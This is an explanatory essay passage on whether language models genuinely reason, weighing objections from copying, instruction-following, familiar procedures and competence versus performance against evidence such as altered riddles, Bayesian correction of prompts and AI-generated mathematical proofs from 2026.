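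The argument works only if the answers change correctly over many variations. It gives little support for treating a single answer of "2 hours" as reasoning, and none if the model's answer changes whenever the prompt does, rightly or wrongly. It also infers a process from a pattern of answers, so a better explanation of the same pattern could overturn it.

### Copying also depends on the context

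A model can follow the context by copying from it. If the altered Dickens line contains "warmest", a copying mechanism outputs "warmest", and if that word is changed to "coldest", the output changes to match. Induction heads can do this with nonsense words, so an answer's dependence on the context isn't enough to show inference.

Copying depends on the words in the prompt, while inference depends on what they imply. Two prompts can share few words but have the same consequence, such as "The boat drifts" and "the crew switch off the engine and let the river carry them". Adding "not" to "London is the capital" reverses the consequence but changes only one word. A mechanism that only copies will treat both London sentences alike, as the smallest Pythia model almost did, and it can't produce "2 hours" from a prompt that doesn't contain it. The objection that following the context is only copying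 therefore holds for simple copying tests, but not for the boat example.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues make a subtler version of this argument, that a model can complete patterns among concepts as well as words. A model shown film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" switched can label a new review in the same reversed way. It can also use meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". They treat this as an extension of the mechanism that repeats a sequence.

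But "copying" is a strained description of this, because the new review isn't in the examples. The model has to recognize the review's sentiment and then apply the reversed labels. That looks much like using a rule to connect premises with a conclusion, even if the examples supplied the rule. Their report that models get worse at repeating random sequences when the tokens were rare in training is more telling, since an exact copying procedure would work equally well on any tokens. This finding is stronger evidence against the exact rule-following that Lawrence and Maasch require than against inference in the looser sense.

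### When an instruction settles which source to use

Many probes include an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. The model then doesn't have to choose between the text and its memory, so a critic may say that following the context shows obedience to the instruction rather than reasoning.

Choosing premises and working out what follows from them are separate tasks. An exam question that begins "Assume that the boat drifts" gives the student a premise, but the student still has to find the answer. Similarly, when a model is told to follow the context, its answer cannot show how it would choose between the context and memorized text, but it can still show how the model uses the premises it was given. Whether the model should trust the context is another question, because the same answer can be right when the model is told to follow the context and wrong when the context is a false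 hint.

Without an instruction, a model has to judge whether the writer meant the change, and a simple calculation shows how it might do so. Suppose a text differs from a famous original in one place, and that 5% of such differences are deliberate and the rest are slips. A particular odd word, such as "warmest", has a probability of 0.1 if the change is deliberate and 0.001 if it is a slip. These numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, gives

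$$P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{odd word}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 0.84$$

For an odd spelling, such as "wosrt", suppose the probabilities are 0.0001 if deliberate and 0.01 if a slip:

$$P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{odd spelling}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.0001}{0.05 \times 0.0001 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0005$$

A model that keeps only changes that are probably deliberate will keep "warmest" but correct "wosrt" to "worst". A corrupted-context probe would score the first answer as following the context and the second as failing to, although the model used the same rule for both. Lawrence and Maasch count this kind of updating as valid reasoning whenever the reasoner applies Bayes' rule exactly, even if the starting figure of 5% is badly wrong. So a model that restores the original wording may have reasoned about the prompt as much as one that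 keeps the change.

The model may not have weighed the evidence, since a spelling checker that keeps dictionary words and corrects everything else would make the same two choices. Changing the starting probability can distinguish the two. Suppose an odd word has a probability of 0.01 if the change is deliberate and 0.001 if it is a slip. With the original starting probability of 5%, the probability that the change is deliberate is about 0.34, so the model should correct the word. If the prompt says that the page comes from a book of parodies, the starting probability might rise to 30%. The result is then about 0.81, so the model should keep the word, whereas the spelling checker would keep it in both cases.

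The calculation applies only when the user wants the text the writer intended. If the user asks for an exact copy, the model should reproduce slips too, however unlikely it is that anyone meant them.

### A familiar procedure on new input

The most important objection for the boat problem is that the training data may have included thousands of river problems, so the model only has to put new numbers into the formula that distance is speed times time. Nwadike and colleagues make this point about school mathematics, where solving the fourth problem of some type may require a search, but solving the ten-thousand-and-first may be closer to muscle memory. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval would also explain the model's answer.

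Much human reasoning also applies something already learned. Someone who concludes that a whale is a mammal uses a form of argument that is over two thousand years old. The education scale used by Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues originally described application as solving a new problem with previously learned information. A student who uses a known formula on an unfamiliar boat meets that description. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues make the standard stricter by also requiring that nobody has supplied the relevant generalization.

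Even research mathematics relies heavily on familiar methods. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to a large set of proofs that OpenAI's models produced in October 2026. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. He found one of his own favorite tricks in the solutions to two problems that he describes as extremely different, but he still calls both solutions deeply creative.

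So using a familiar procedure doesn't rule out reasoning. A better test is how much the model had to work out to see that the procedure applied. The wording of the ordinary boat problem makes the formula almost obvious, but in the altered version the model has to notice that the usual first step is wrong, which is a small but real achievement. The objection is stronger when a model applies the procedure in familiar wording but fails to apply it when the wording changes. That suggests a rule tied to certain phrases, and calling it reasoning would lead people to expect too much of it.

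### From recitation to inability

If the model answers 12 instead, it may still be able to reason about the boat, since a model can have an ability without using it on a particular occasion. Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, call having an ability competence and using it performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They complain that researchers readily apply the distinction when a model succeeds but rarely when it fails.

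Some people doubt that language models deserve this allowance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behavior directly reflects its competence, so its failures show a lack of competence. This view has some merit. Models don't get nervous before a test, and researchers should show that an excuse from human psychology applies to models before using it.

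However, models face their own obstacles to showing competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so its failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that couldn't answer a psychological test in the required format but showed the relevant competence in the probabilities it gave to different completions. The 2023 work on prompting likewise uses a model's probabilities to assess competence and its replies to questions to assess performance. In the small addition model that had memorized wrong sums, the correct first digit was often readable one layer before the memorized answer replaced it.

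An explanation that excuses a model's failure has to be testable, or it could excuse any failure. *Deflating Deflationism* requires it to account for the failure better than a lack of the ability would. In the boat example, the remembered problem is a plausible explanation only if the model does better when the wording is unfamiliar.

The same reasoning applies to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Farajtabar and other Apple researchers gave thinking models increasingly difficult puzzles. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy collapsed completely. The models wrote less as the hardest puzzles got harder, even though they had tokens left, so a lack of space doesn't explain the collapse. The researchers concluded that the models fail to use explicit algorithms and reason inconsistently. Bubeck told Quanta that the collapse came from a quirk in how companies trained models that are now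 obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have it. If he is right, the models tended to stop early, which is at least as much a failure to use an ability as a lack of one.

### Riddle errors beside new proofs

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 80 years. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model proved him wrong. For some fixed number $\varepsilon$ greater than zero, there are arrangements of more and more points with

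$$\text{number of unit distances} \geq n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports an estimate that this means roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and people then refined the presentation with Codex, another OpenAI model.

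Recitation can't explain this proof, because no earlier proof existed. As with an altered riddle, the most common answer in a model's training data would have been wrong, because most experts believed the conjecture.

A familiar procedure explains more of it. The model replaced the simple number system that corresponds to the square grid with a sequence of increasingly complex ones. Alon and colleagues point out that number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, and that others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to use them for this problem and let their complexity grow without limit. Thomas Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and a wide knowledge of technical methods, while Arul Shankar sees original and ingenious ideas.

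Timothy Gowers suggests measuring what lies between these two descriptions by the length of the shortest series of hints an expert would need to find the proof. The boat problem requires no hints. The unit distance proof evidently required some, since generations of experts had missed it. By this measure, the model did much more than put new numbers into a formula, even though it invented few of its tools. Its use of number theory in plane geometry also looks much like the linguist's use of grammatical knowledge on an unknown language. This makes it hard to maintain that language models understand what they know but never apply it.

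Gowers was relieved that the result was a disproof, because patience and trial and error can produce a counterexample, whereas a proof would have required deep insight. But in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that the others include a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

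These proofs don't settle the dispute about how models reach their answers. Kambhampati accepts the unit distance result but doubts that the written steps describe how the model found it. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of those steps, so outsiders can't run the tests that Nwadike and colleagues propose. Someone who defines reasoning as exact rule-following can also object that a system that only appears to reason might have produced a correct proof. But for anyone who judges reasoning by what a system can work out from given premises, proofs like these are far better evidence than any corrupted-context probe.

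Proofs such as the unit distance proof are evidence that a model can reason, but they don't show that it does so every time. There appear to be no published riddle scores for the model behind that proof, and the failures on altered riddles came from other models. A model could prove a theorem and still answer an altered riddle by saying that the cowboy's horse is named Sunday. That answer would still be wrong, and it would show that the model hadn't used its ability on that occasion.

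OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems for the results it released in October, and the model had no published result on roughly nine out of ten. Those failures don't show that the model can't do mathematics, because the problems are extremely hard. Difficulty doesn't explain a failure on an altered riddle in the same way.
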